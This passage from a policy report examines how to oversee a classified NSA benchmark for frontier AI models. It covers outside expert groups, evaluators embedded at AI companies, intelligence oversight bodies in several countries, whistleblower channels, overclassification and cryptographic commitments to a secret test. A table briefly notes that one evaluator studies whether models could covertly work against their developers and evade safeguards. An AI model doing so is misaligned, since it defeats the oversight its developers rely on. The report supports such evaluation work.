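JASON's independence did not protect its funding, and in 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew its contract. A congressman revealed the decision at a hearing, where the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration said she had found JASON's members knowledgeable (Defense News, 2019). Her agency then agreed to pay for the group. *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that members of both parties in both chambers warned that cancellation could deprive security agencies of "sober and sound advice". The Pentagon cancelled the Navy's scientific advisory committee at about the same time, and that committee did not get its funding back (Lobner, 2019). JASON seems to have survived because it had a second customer and supporters in Congress who knew what it did.

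Washington Headquarters Services' *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a Pentagon notice from May 2026, describes JASON as a group of about 70 scholars, managed by the MITRE Corporation under a contract due to expire on 27 August. The Pentagon was looking for an organisation to manage the group after that. It is not clear whether the Pentagon has signed a new contract.

The notice requires at least four meetings a year, which suggests that a group like JASON could examine the design of the NSA's benchmark every year but couldn't check the result for each new model within 30 days. Such a group also depends on agencies to pay for its studies, so the NSA or somebody else would have to be willing to pay for a review of the benchmark.

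### Research centres as assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, proposed a more permanent arrangement. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (FAS, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, so no outside technical experts can catch errors. The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. Universities or nonprofits run these centres for the government under long-term agreements. The federation names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a MITRE centre. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

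The centres in this plan already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. In this respect the plan is better than the federal programme for approving cloud services, which the federation cites as a model. Mondaq notes that cloud companies in that programme hire and pay their own assessors.

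But the centres are funded largely by the department the NSA belongs to. One of the four, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, has long worked mainly for the NSA. Its mathematicians may be as capable as anyone of finding a faulty task, but a director who has to renew an agreement with the NSA has a reason to report it gently. The mathematicians may also share the NSA's methods. If the NSA's own checks miss ten faulty tasks, a centre that uses different methods might find seven of them, while one whose staff learned the same methods might find only two.

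The proposal is also unclear about how much the centres would assess. It calls them assessors of evaluation standards, but also refers to the models they would assess. A centre that only ran the NSA's benchmark on new models might notice scoring errors or weak elicitation without asking whether 50 tasks was a sensible threshold.

An earlier proposal, FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would have the Commerce Department sponsor a new research centre. The centre would not depend on the Pentagon for its budget, but it would take time to build, and Commerce has its own stake in the dispute over who should test models. Whichever department pays, the centre's independence would depend heavily on its contract. A Pentagon-funded centre could be fairly independent if it could choose which tasks to examine, send its findings to Commerce and Congress as well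 as the NSA, and keep its funding after an unwelcome report.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have moved faster than the government to give outside experts access, though they have kept a good deal of control. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access like that of employees, then began negotiating the terms. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

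On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing what was removed (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

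OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work, which is more narrowly defined than METR's work at Anthropic.

| Company | Evaluator | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assesses risks, incidents and company practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviews one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons |
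| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Still being arranged, but to include testing models' abilities and behaviour |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Asks whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them |
| OpenAI | METR | Examines alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
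| OpenAI | Transluce | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). One evaluator, Apollo, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

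Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, a colleague who has read about the case may hesitate to tell an evaluator about a worrying result.

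Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are also a problem. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in a company should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funds.

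Outside evaluators in these arrangements can still object publicly more freely than cleared experts can. METR can tell the public that Anthropic removed something important from a report, and it can stop working with a company and explain why. A cleared scientist who hinted at what the NSA had removed might be breaking the law. So far, though, the arrangements have produced mostly promises, since OpenAI's evaluators have only just started and SecureBio needs approval before it publishes.

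None of these evaluators can check the NSA's benchmark, because a company can't give them access to a classified test. But they will sometimes examine a model that the NSA has also tested. If METR reported that a model could take over a well-defended network, and the NSA had scored the same model far below its threshold, a cleared auditor who compared the two results would know which tasks to look at first.

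## Oversight bodies that can see secrets

An auditor comparing METR's findings about a model with the NSA's score for it would need a legal right to read the NSA's file and colleagues who could interpret it. She would also need to be able to start without an invitation, keep her job if her findings reflected badly on the NSA, and tell the public at least part of what she found. Few overseers meet all these conditions, and some in the United States have become weaker since January 2025.

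| Body | Access to documents | Technical staff | Can start an inquiry | Protection from dismissal | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Their own agency's records, though some agency heads can stop an inquiry | Varies by office | Yes | Weak in practice | Yes, without classified parts |
| US Government Accountability Office | Most records, but limited for intelligence | Yes | Yes, though most requests come from Congress | Strong | Yes, without classified parts |
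| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Any agency's, within its counterterrorism remit | Few | Only with a quorum | Disputed in court | Yes, without classified parts |
| US surveillance court advisers | What the court thinks relevant | Some are technical experts | No | The court chooses them for each case | No, but the government reviews major rulings for release |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Broad, but ministers can withhold sensitive material | Too few staff for specialists, by its own account in 2025 | Yes | Members serve until Parliament dissolves, unless their House removes them | Yes, after the prime minister's check |
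| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | Everything except cabinet confidences | Yes | Yes | Removal only for cause | Yearly summaries and special reports |
| Dutch approval body (TIB) | The agency's request and supporting material | Room for one expert among three members | No | Fixed terms | Yearly report |
| Dutch review body (CTIVD) | Direct access to the agencies' systems | Can hire experts | Yes | Fixed terms | As much as secrecy allows |
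| Norway's EOS Committee | Direct access to the services' systems | A technology department | Yes | Fixed terms | Yes, but the services decide what is classified |

The Norwegian and Dutch review bodies do best on these measures, but they mainly check whether agencies obey the law, not whether they do their work well. If the NSA set its threshold for covered frontier models so high that no model ever reached it, the decision would be bad but lawful, so an American copy of either body would have little basis for criticizing it. NSIRA can also review whether an agency acted reasonably, which is closer to judging the quality of its decisions.

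### American inspectors and auditors

By reading original records, inspectors general have found errors that judges missed. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Judges had approved the first application and three renewals, but they saw only what the FBI gave them. The inspector general's staff then tried to check 29 other applications against the files that should have supported them. They could not get files for four, and found apparent errors in all of the other 25.

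The Justice Department later said that nearly all of those errors were minor, so the sample doesn't show that judges would have refused many of the requests. But nobody could have known how serious the errors were without the files. An inspector general checking the NSA's benchmark would similarly need the records of what each model did, as well as its score.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again. The offices kept their legal powers, and the president has since chosen new heads for several of them. Inspectors general now know that the notice rule gives them little protection if they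 criticise a decision the White House cares about.

The head of the Government Accountability Office is much safer, since only Congress can remove them during their 15-year term. The last head finished his term in December 2025, and an acting head took over. But the office has limited access to intelligence work. In 2011, the director of national intelligence directed agencies to cooperate with the office, but generally kept its auditors away from core intelligence work, such as collection, analysis and funding. That directive still seems to be in force. The office could probably audit how the Commerce Department handled the June order against Anthropic. If the office asked for the benchmark, the NSA might call the benchmark intelligence work, although testing an American company's product isn't obviously that.

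American overseers are divided in much the same way as the agencies they oversee. The NSA's inspector general can read the NSA's test results and the Commerce Department's can read the file on an export order, but neither has a right to the other's records. They could investigate together, as five inspectors general did with the Bush administration's surveillance programme. Those five reported in 2009, nearly eight years after the programme began, and only because Congress had ordered them to.

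### The privacy board and the court's advisers

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read records across agencies, but it lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. That left one member, and the board needs three to act. Two of the dismissed members sued. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, warned for the Brennan Center that the case could affect other agencies too. According to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, their lawyer told an appeals court in November 2026 that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted the clause saying that members served at the president's pleasure. The court does not seem to have ruled yet, and there is no public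 sign that the board has regained its quorum.

The board's staff still publish studies, including one in spring 2026 on Section 702, a law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each target. According to *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post in favour of renewing the law, FBI searches of this material for information about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and 98.5% complied with the newest rules. When the full board reported on the same law in 2023, its members split three to two over whether a court should approve such searches, and the minority published its reasons. Congress can still get evidence from the staff, but it no longer sees where board members with the same access disagree.

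The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance for foreign intelligence, normally hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has been able to call on outside advisers with security clearances, most of them lawyers, who can argue against the government's position. Under a 2024 law, the court normally appoints an adviser for its yearly review of Section 702.

Some evidence suggests that an adviser can change a result. When the government wanted to use Section 702 material to vet people entering the country, an adviser pointed out that this might expose Americans' identities, an objection the government had no reason to raise. The court then limited what the NSA could pass on, generally to information needed to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking. A Volokh Conspiracy post suggested that these limits might go too far.

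No one is known to have the job of challenging the testers' findings when officials review a frontier model. An adviser with a security clearance could have the same 30 days as the testers and argue that they had missed a danger or that the evidence didn't justify a restriction. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has such advisers, but they see only what the judges consider relevant and can't appeal on their own. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to strengthen their role, but the proposal never became law.

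### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain's parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee has good access to secrets but few people to read them. Its nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, routinely see highly classified material. Their staff, however, are employed by the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and includes two intelligence units that the committee oversees. In the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), members complained that the Cabinet Office had ignored promises to protect their staff from pressure. They also said the committee had at times been unable to do what the law required.

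The committee's allocation fell from 15.1 posts in 2013 to nine in 2024–25, and its budget from £1.84 million to £1.425 million. Over the same period, three of the organisations it oversees grew from a little over 650 staff to nearly 1,600. Those three had about 43 staff for each of the committee's posts in 2013 and about 175 in 2024–25.

The government accepted at least part of the committee's complaint, though a committee that wants more money has a reason to overstate its problems. In April 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in a written answer titled *Intelligence and Security Committee* that the department had agreed to the funding increase the committee wanted (Jarvis, 2026). Moving the staff out of the Cabinet Office would probably require a change in the law. In *Watching the watchers*, Tyrie (2026) proposed legislation on this and on the committee's powers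 to gather information, hear whistleblowers and publish.

Before the committee can publish a report, the prime minister must confirm that it contains nothing that would harm the agencies' work. This lets a government delay a report that is merely embarrassing. The committee expected to publish its study of Russian influence in March 2019, but the report came out in July 2020, after a general election. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says the delay seemed to be about the committee's conclusions, not about secrets.

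In 2026, after MPs demanded documents about Lord Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, Parliament had the committee rule on which passages the government could black out for national security. Paul reports in *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog* that by May the committee had ruled on 337 documents and had complained that ministers were removing other material far too broadly and without authority. In November Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's top official, wrote to the chairman that further documents might come to the committee for the same check. Congress could ask a cleared committee to check redactions to the White House's framework for reviewing AI models in a similar way, though a president would be freer than a British minister to refuse.

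Good access to secrets doesn't guarantee true answers. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told three courts that it had neither confirmed nor denied that a man known as Agent X was its informant. But one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that the man was an informant, according to the Associated Press' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about* (2026). LBC's *MI5 under scrutiny after report finds 'serious failings'* reports that in July 2026 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance, criticised "systemic failures" in MI5's handling of the case. The journalist had no clearance, but he knew MI5's account was false because he had been part of the conversation.

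### Searching the agencies' own computers

Overseers who can search an agency's systems directly depend less on what it chooses to show them. Norway's EOS Committee can do this, and the intelligence and security services it oversees don't learn which searches it has run. Parliament elects its seven members, who can't be sitting legislators or have worked for the services. They work part-time, but their secretariat has 27 full-time staff and its own technology department, according to the committee's administrative report (EOS-utvalget, *Årsrapport 2025*, 2026). In 2025 the committee made 18 inspections and opened 26 cases on its own initiative (EOS Committee, *Annual report for 2025*, 2026).

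In November 2025 the committee told parliament that the Norwegian Intelligence Service had unlawfully stored the content of communications it had collected in bulk from cables crossing the border. The difficulty was partly technical, because Norwegian law treats the content of a message differently from data about who sent it and when, and the service had bought software that was not designed for its needs. EOS-utvalget's *Særskilt melding* (2025) explains that the committee can write to parliament outside its annual report about anything members should know at once and, by custom, about other important cases.

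The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence agencies between two bodies. The agencies need the TIB's approval before they use certain intrusive powers, and the CTIVD checks afterwards what they did. CTIVD inspectors can search the agencies' systems and enter their buildings, and staff must answer their questions, under oath if necessary, according to the CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). The government plans to replace the two with a single body.

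The CTIVD recently investigated an information silo. Police had arrested two people on suspicion of leaking secrets they handled for the national counterterrorism coordinator. The CTIVD concluded in late 2025 that the AIVD, the civilian intelligence agency, would have done its vetting and security work better if its departments had shared information continuously. It accepted that the agency needed compartments but said they should not hinder its work. An outsider who saw only the AIVD's final vetting decisions could not have worked this out.

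### What these bodies have found about AI

Canada has begun the broadest review. On 27 October 2025, its National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) told ministers it would examine how departments define, use and govern AI in national security and intelligence work. NSIRA's letter, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says reviewers may ask for access to systems and inspect some independently. Some of the agencies' uses are fairly ordinary. For example, Canada's spy service planned to test AI in early 2026 for transcribing and translating recordings, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026).

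NSIRA does not seem to have published any findings yet. According to NSIRA, it first sends each classified report to the ministers concerned, and the public normally gets a summary, with the agencies' replies, in a report on the previous calendar year. So even if reviewers finish in 2026, most readers may have to wait until well into 2027. NSIRA can report sooner by sending parliament a special report, which it first did with a review of how intelligence on Chinese political interference reached officials.

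Norway's oversight committee inspected the intelligence service's headquarters four times in 2025 and paid special attention to the service's use of AI, according to the Norwegian parliament. But the committee's annual report has no section on AI in its findings about the service. The CTIVD, the Dutch oversight body, has announced an exploratory inquiry into AI and automated data analysis.

The CTIVD's report on bulk datasets, which the government sent to parliament in July 2026, is probably the most informative publication from these bodies on the risks of AI. The Dutch government acknowledged that many of the findings stemmed from poor technical management of the data and weak control over who could use it. An agency that can't establish who has used a dataset will also struggle to establish what an AI tool did with it. Ministers accepted most of the recommendations wholly or in part, according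 to the government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026).

These reviews all concern agencies' own use of AI or data. None covers whether officials judged a company's model correctly before its release, and no American overseer seems to have published a review of the NSA's benchmark, the framework or the June order.

### Which failure each reform would fix

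Senator Rockefeller could not evaluate the NSA's surveillance programme in 2003 because he had nobody to consult. Giving every legislator on a relevant committee an aide with access to compartmented information would address this problem. Senators can already have such an aide. The House could allow the same for its members without passing a law, though the executive branch would still have to grant the clearances. A new aide might still wait months for clearance and might know nothing about AI.

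A technical office for Congress could supply technical knowledge that members may lack. The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 is still on the books, so Congress could revive the office by funding it again, though it does not seem to be planning to. The office had experience with secret programmes. In 1988 it warned that the software for President Reagan's planned missile defence had a significant chance of failing catastrophically in its first real battle. The Pentagon refused to declassify some chapters of that study, but the warning was public. Since 2019 the Government Accountability Office has had a technology team that does some of the same work, but the GAO has limited access to intelligence.

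Expertise inside each committee won't help if the committees hold different facts. In the water pump example, the intelligence committees might hear about the foreign attackers, the homeland security committees about the pumps, and the commerce committees about the model. A joint session would let members combine these facts, and the two intelligence committees jointly investigated the September 11 attacks in 2002. But the agencies would have to let everyone in the room hear everything. If each agency left out what it normally told only its own committee, the session could go much like the New York meeting of June 2001.

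Fixed notification deadlines would help when Congress doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Suppose the NSA had seven days to tell Congress that a model had crossed its threshold, and the company gave officials the full 30 days before release. Legislators would then have about three weeks to ask questions. A quarterly report would arrive during the review only about a third of the time. Officials could also be required to report any request to delay a release, which might have alerted Congress sooner to the request made to OpenAI.

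No bill setting such deadlines for model reviews seems to have passed either chamber. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### A channel for people with classified evidence

An agency can meet every reporting deadline and still leave out awkward facts, so overseers also need to hear from people inside it. American law lets intelligence employees take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.

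In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this channel to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The committees learned of the complaint only because the inspector general wrote to them in September, and they received it about two weeks later. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

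The channel eventually worked because one official was willing to tell Congress that something was missing. A stronger law could let the inspector general send a complaint straight to the committees when the deadline passes. It could also let intelligence employees who suffer retaliation go to court, since they now depend mostly on reviews inside the executive branch. An NSA tester who reported that her superiors had cleared a dangerous model would have to rely on the current system to protect her career.

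The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in May 2025, would protect people at AI companies who report dangers or violations. It would not cover the NSA tester, and it does not seem to have passed either chamber. In the Netherlands, current and former intelligence staff can report suspected wrongdoing to the CTIVD's complaints department. According to the AIVD's *Aanbieding CTIVD rapport afhandeling melding misstand* (2026), it sent a minister its report on one such case in December 2025. The minister replied that parliament would get the public version as soon as possible.

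### Leaks, privilege, delay and capture

Officials who resist wider access usually warn about leaks, and they can point to a few cases involving overseers. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see an unclassified draft of its report on the Iran-Contra affair. In June 2002 reporters learned of two intercepted messages within hours after the NSA's director described them to the joint congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks. The FBI investigated, but prosecutors charged nobody. In 2018 the Senate committee's former head of security pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, though prosecutors did not charge him with leaking classified information.

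The best-known large leaks, such as Snowden's, came from people who worked for the agencies. This is weaker evidence in overseers' favour than it seems, because so few overseers have access. Suppose that legislators and their cleared aides number 4,000, out of four million clearance holders. If they leaked as often as everyone else, they would account for only one leak in 1,000. A short list of known cases therefore can't show that overseers are safer than officials, especially since the source of most leaks is never named. The list does suggest that clearing a few dozen more aides would raise the total risk very little, except in the smallest compartments.

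Presidents also object that the Constitution lets them decide who sees national security information. They can cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 case about a Navy worker's clearance, in which the Supreme Court said this authority comes mainly from the Constitution and not from Congress. But in the 1970s, when the executive branch tried to stop AT&T from giving a House subcommittee records of wiretaps, an appeals court refused to treat either side's claim as absolute. It proposed that the subcommittee's staff read edited memos and check a sample against the originals. Congress could check the NSA's benchmark in the same way, by having two cleared specialists inspect 20 tasks that they choose themselves.

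The objection about delay is strongest when an overseer must approve something in advance. The Netherlands passed a temporary law, in force since July 2024, that moved some of the TIB's prior checks on operations against hostile hackers to supervision by the CTIVD while an operation is under way. The intelligence services carried out the first review of this law themselves, with the overseers' findings attached separately, according to the Dutch government's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025). Much of the evidence about delay comes from agencies with an interest in fewer checks. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies there, said that unnecessary delays by the agencies and the government helped push a report on foreign partnerships, begun in 2019, to December 2023.

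Oversight can also make officials too cautious. The American privacy board's staff worried that the new rules had discouraged FBI agents from making proper searches, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. If officials had to defend every approval of a model to a committee but never explain a refusal, they might refuse too often. An overseer could reduce this bias by reviewing samples of both approvals and refusals.

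A new body could also become too sympathetic to the agencies it oversees. Norway tries to prevent this by excluding former intelligence officers and allowing members only one reappointment, although this means losing people who know where to look. The EOS Committee's chair still left in February 2025 to become minister of justice and public security, with responsibility for the police security service she had been overseeing. Nothing suggests that she had been lenient with it. Requiring departing chairs to wait two years before joining the government would remove the temptation to be lenient, but it might also put off some of the best candidates.

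## Publishing more without exposing what must stay secret

Even if a government gave security clearances to many more overseers, most experts, voters and legislators still could not check its decisions. It could help them by keeping fewer secrets and by publishing the harmless parts of those it keeps. Officials from both American parties agree that agencies classify too much, but nobody has a good measure of the excess.

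### Where the estimate of 50 to 90% comes from

Senator Gary Peters opened a March 2023 hearing by saying that experts estimate agencies could safely publish 50 to 90% of classified material (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Modernizing the Government's Classification System*, 2023). Goitein, one of the witnesses, repeated the range, and the notes to her written statement trace each figure to a different official.

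The lower figure comes from Carol Haave, a Pentagon official who testified to a House subcommittee in August 2004. According to the congressional transcript, the chairman asked each witness whether overclassification was closer to 10% or 90%. Haave said she didn't know. When he insisted that she knew more than most, she offered, "How about if I say 50/50?" William Leonard, who ran the Information Security Oversight Office, the government body that oversees classification, put the figure above 50%. But he included information that met the legal test for secrecy but that he thought officials should have released.

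The upper figure comes from Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan. In 1991 he estimated that only 10% of classification served the "legitimate protection of secrets". The Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan panel that reported in 1997, quoted him alongside much lower official figures for unnecessary classification. In 1992, for example, the oversight office reviewed nearly 11,000 classified documents and found that only 1.5% clearly did not warrant classification. The commission suspected that precise measurement might be futile.

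Later reviews did not settle the matter. In 2006 the oversight office sampled records that agencies had removed from the open shelves of the National Archives and judged 24% of the removals clearly inappropriate and another 12% questionable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*. The records were mostly old, so the result is weak evidence about a recent test report. The Pentagon's inspector general found discrepancies in 70% of the documents he reviewed, but many of these were faulty markings rather than needless secrets. He also had no agreed definition of overclassification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* points out.

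Some of the disagreement may come from what people count. Suppose each of 100 ten-page documents contains one page of real secrets. A reviewer who counts documents will find none wrongly classified, while one who counts pages will conclude that 90% of the material could be public. The age of the material matters too. William Crowell, a former deputy director of the NSA, told the 2004 hearing that agencies mostly classified advanced technology correctly at first but kept it secret for too long. If he was right, a test of AI models could warrant classification at first but not two years later.

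### Why officials mark too much

An official who discloses a secret can lose her job or go to prison, but according to Goitein, nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying too much. At a public meeting in January 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, recalled what her training had taught her: "You never want to be the gal who underclassifies" (ClearanceJobs). In The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, a former intelligence officer admits that he disciplined people for mishandling documents, even by accident, but never for overclassifying them.

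Habit and poor instructions add to the problem. John Fitzpatrick, who also once ran the oversight office, told the 2023 hearing that a reply to a classified email normally carries the same marking, and that he used to receive classified invitations to lunch. Analysts who want to classify more accurately depend on their agency's classification guides. In the 2024 fiscal year, the oversight office examined nine of these guides, from the Commerce and State departments and the Pentagon's research agency, and found fault with eight (Information Security Oversight Office, *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*, 2025).

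Goitein and Shapiro (2011), in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, proposed changing officials' incentives. Officials would fill in a short electronic form explaining each classification decision, inspectors general would audit samples of their work, and repeated failures would bring penalties. Anyone who successfully challenged a marking would get a small cash award. If each form took a minute, the nearly 50 million derivative decisions of 2017 would require about 400 full-time workers, a modest addition to a system that costs more than $18 billion a year, though agencies might still complain about the paperwork. A bigger risk is that officials would paste the same explanation into every form, so the proposal depends heavily on the audits.

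### Summaries written for release

Officials sometimes classify a whole document to protect one detail. The Moynihan Commission found a memo inviting employees' relatives to a "family day" at an intelligence agency. It was classified because the person who signed it was under cover. Without that name, the memo could have gone to anyone.

An NSA tester could avoid this by writing a page for release when she writes her secret report, while she still remembers which details are sensitive. If a model had taken over a simulated water pump, the page could give the kind of system, the number of attempts and the testers' confidence, but leave out the make of pump and the method. A colleague writing the page two years later would probably cut more, because he wouldn't know which details were safe to release.

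The main danger is a summary that makes the agency look better than it should or, like the public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq, leaves out who disagreed. Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, recommends a technique from Canadian oversight reports, which replace a secret passage with a general description in square brackets, such as "[a specific document]". He wants the court or oversight body that wrote the report to write these descriptions too, and the agency to check only that they contain no secrets. This safeguard doesn't work when the agency writes the report, as it would for a test of an AI model. An auditor with a security clearance would then have to compare the summary with the original.

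### Appeals to an independent panel

Anyone who thinks an agency has wrongly refused to declassify a document can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which consists of officials from several agencies and decides by majority. Its rulings bind the whole government, and only the president can overturn them. Between 1996 and the 2015 fiscal year the panel reviewed over 2,400 documents and released more of the text in over 1,800 of them, or about 75%, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). The panel declassified 694 in full.

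The panel's reversal rate is a poor measure of overclassification, though it is often quoted as one. The Information Security Oversight Office put the rate at 83% in the first couple of years, and the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* quotes a later count of 64%. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) explains that a small group of researchers files most of the appeals. They presumably choose cases they expect to win, and most of the documents have been historical. The rate does show that security officials often reject a colleague's claim of secrecy when that colleague no longer controls the decision. This is why Blanton (2005), in *Archive Director Testifies Before Congressional Hearing*, wanted an independent review board at every major agency.

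The panel is far too slow to help with an AI model. In August 2026 it had over 1,200 appeals waiting, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under new procedures the panel can vote to send such cases back to the agency and track them there, but this may reduce its backlog more than it reduces requesters' waits. In September the panel released records on the 2001 terrorist attacks, and one of the appeals it ruled on dated from 2022.

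Legislators don't have full use of the panel either. Congress's auditors found in 2021 that a member could challenge a classification at the Defense or State departments but could not appeal to the panel if the challenge failed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An appeal over a frontier model would need a shorter route, perhaps a ruling within ten days from officials outside the NSA. Such a deadline would work only if the panel had specialists who could judge the NSA's technical reasons.

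### Expiry dates

The American version of automatic expiry takes a lot of work, even though it should make appeals unnecessary. Goitein told the 2023 hearing that agencies pass an old document from one to another, each looking for its own secrets, and that a single exempt word can keep the whole document closed. A separate law generally requires a line-by-line search for nuclear information. Only about half of the documents reviewed are declassified, and she put the backlog at about 600 million pages. Thomas Blanton, whose research group collects declassified records, told the same hearing that he had requested papers on one meeting between President George W. Bush and outside experts who had no clearances. The archivists found 1,600 classified pages and expected the request to take 12 years just to reach the review queue.

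Keeping a test of AI models classified for 25 years by default makes little sense when the models may be obsolete in two. Classification guides already have to give a date or an event for declassification. A hacking task could sensibly be declassified once the agency has stopped using it and the manufacturer has fixed the flaw. The agency would then publish the task unless a senior official signed a reason for keeping it secret. Developers might learn from old tasks how the testers write new ones, so the agency could reasonably publish only a random sample.

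Congress can also order a release by law. It did so in 2022 for information on the September 11 attacks, but it told the director of national intelligence to declassify the material "appropriately", which left much of the choice to the director (Congressional Research Service, *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*, 2025). Blanton preferred the law on records of President Kennedy's assassination, under which agencies had to show harm and a board weighed that harm against the public interest.

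### Publishing a fingerprint of the test

An agency can prove that it has not quietly changed a secret test without showing the test to the public. The method, called a cryptographic commitment, relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the fingerprint or to make a second file that matches it. For the NSA's benchmark, a commitment could work like this:

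1. The NSA puts the tasks, the scoring program and the threshold into one file, and adds a long random number that it keeps secret.
2. It runs the file through the hash function and publishes the fingerprint somewhere it can't alter later, such as the printed Federal Register.
3. It tests models as usual.
4. A cleared auditor later receives the file, including the random number, and computes the fingerprint herself.
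5. If her fingerprint matches the published one, the file is the same as it was on the day of publication. If it doesn't, somebody has changed it.

The random number matters because some secrets are easy to guess. If the NSA published a fingerprint of the threshold alone, and the threshold was a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone could compute all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

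Suppose the threshold was 50 in August, and in October a favoured company's model scored 52. If an official then raised the threshold to 55 and backdated the change, an auditor who checked the file would discover it. The NSA could still correct a faulty task by publishing a new fingerprint and recording the reason. Outsiders would then know when the test had changed, but not how.

If the agency won't show an auditor the whole test, it can publish a separate fingerprint for each task, each made with its own random number. If officials had secretly altered ten of 100 tasks, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

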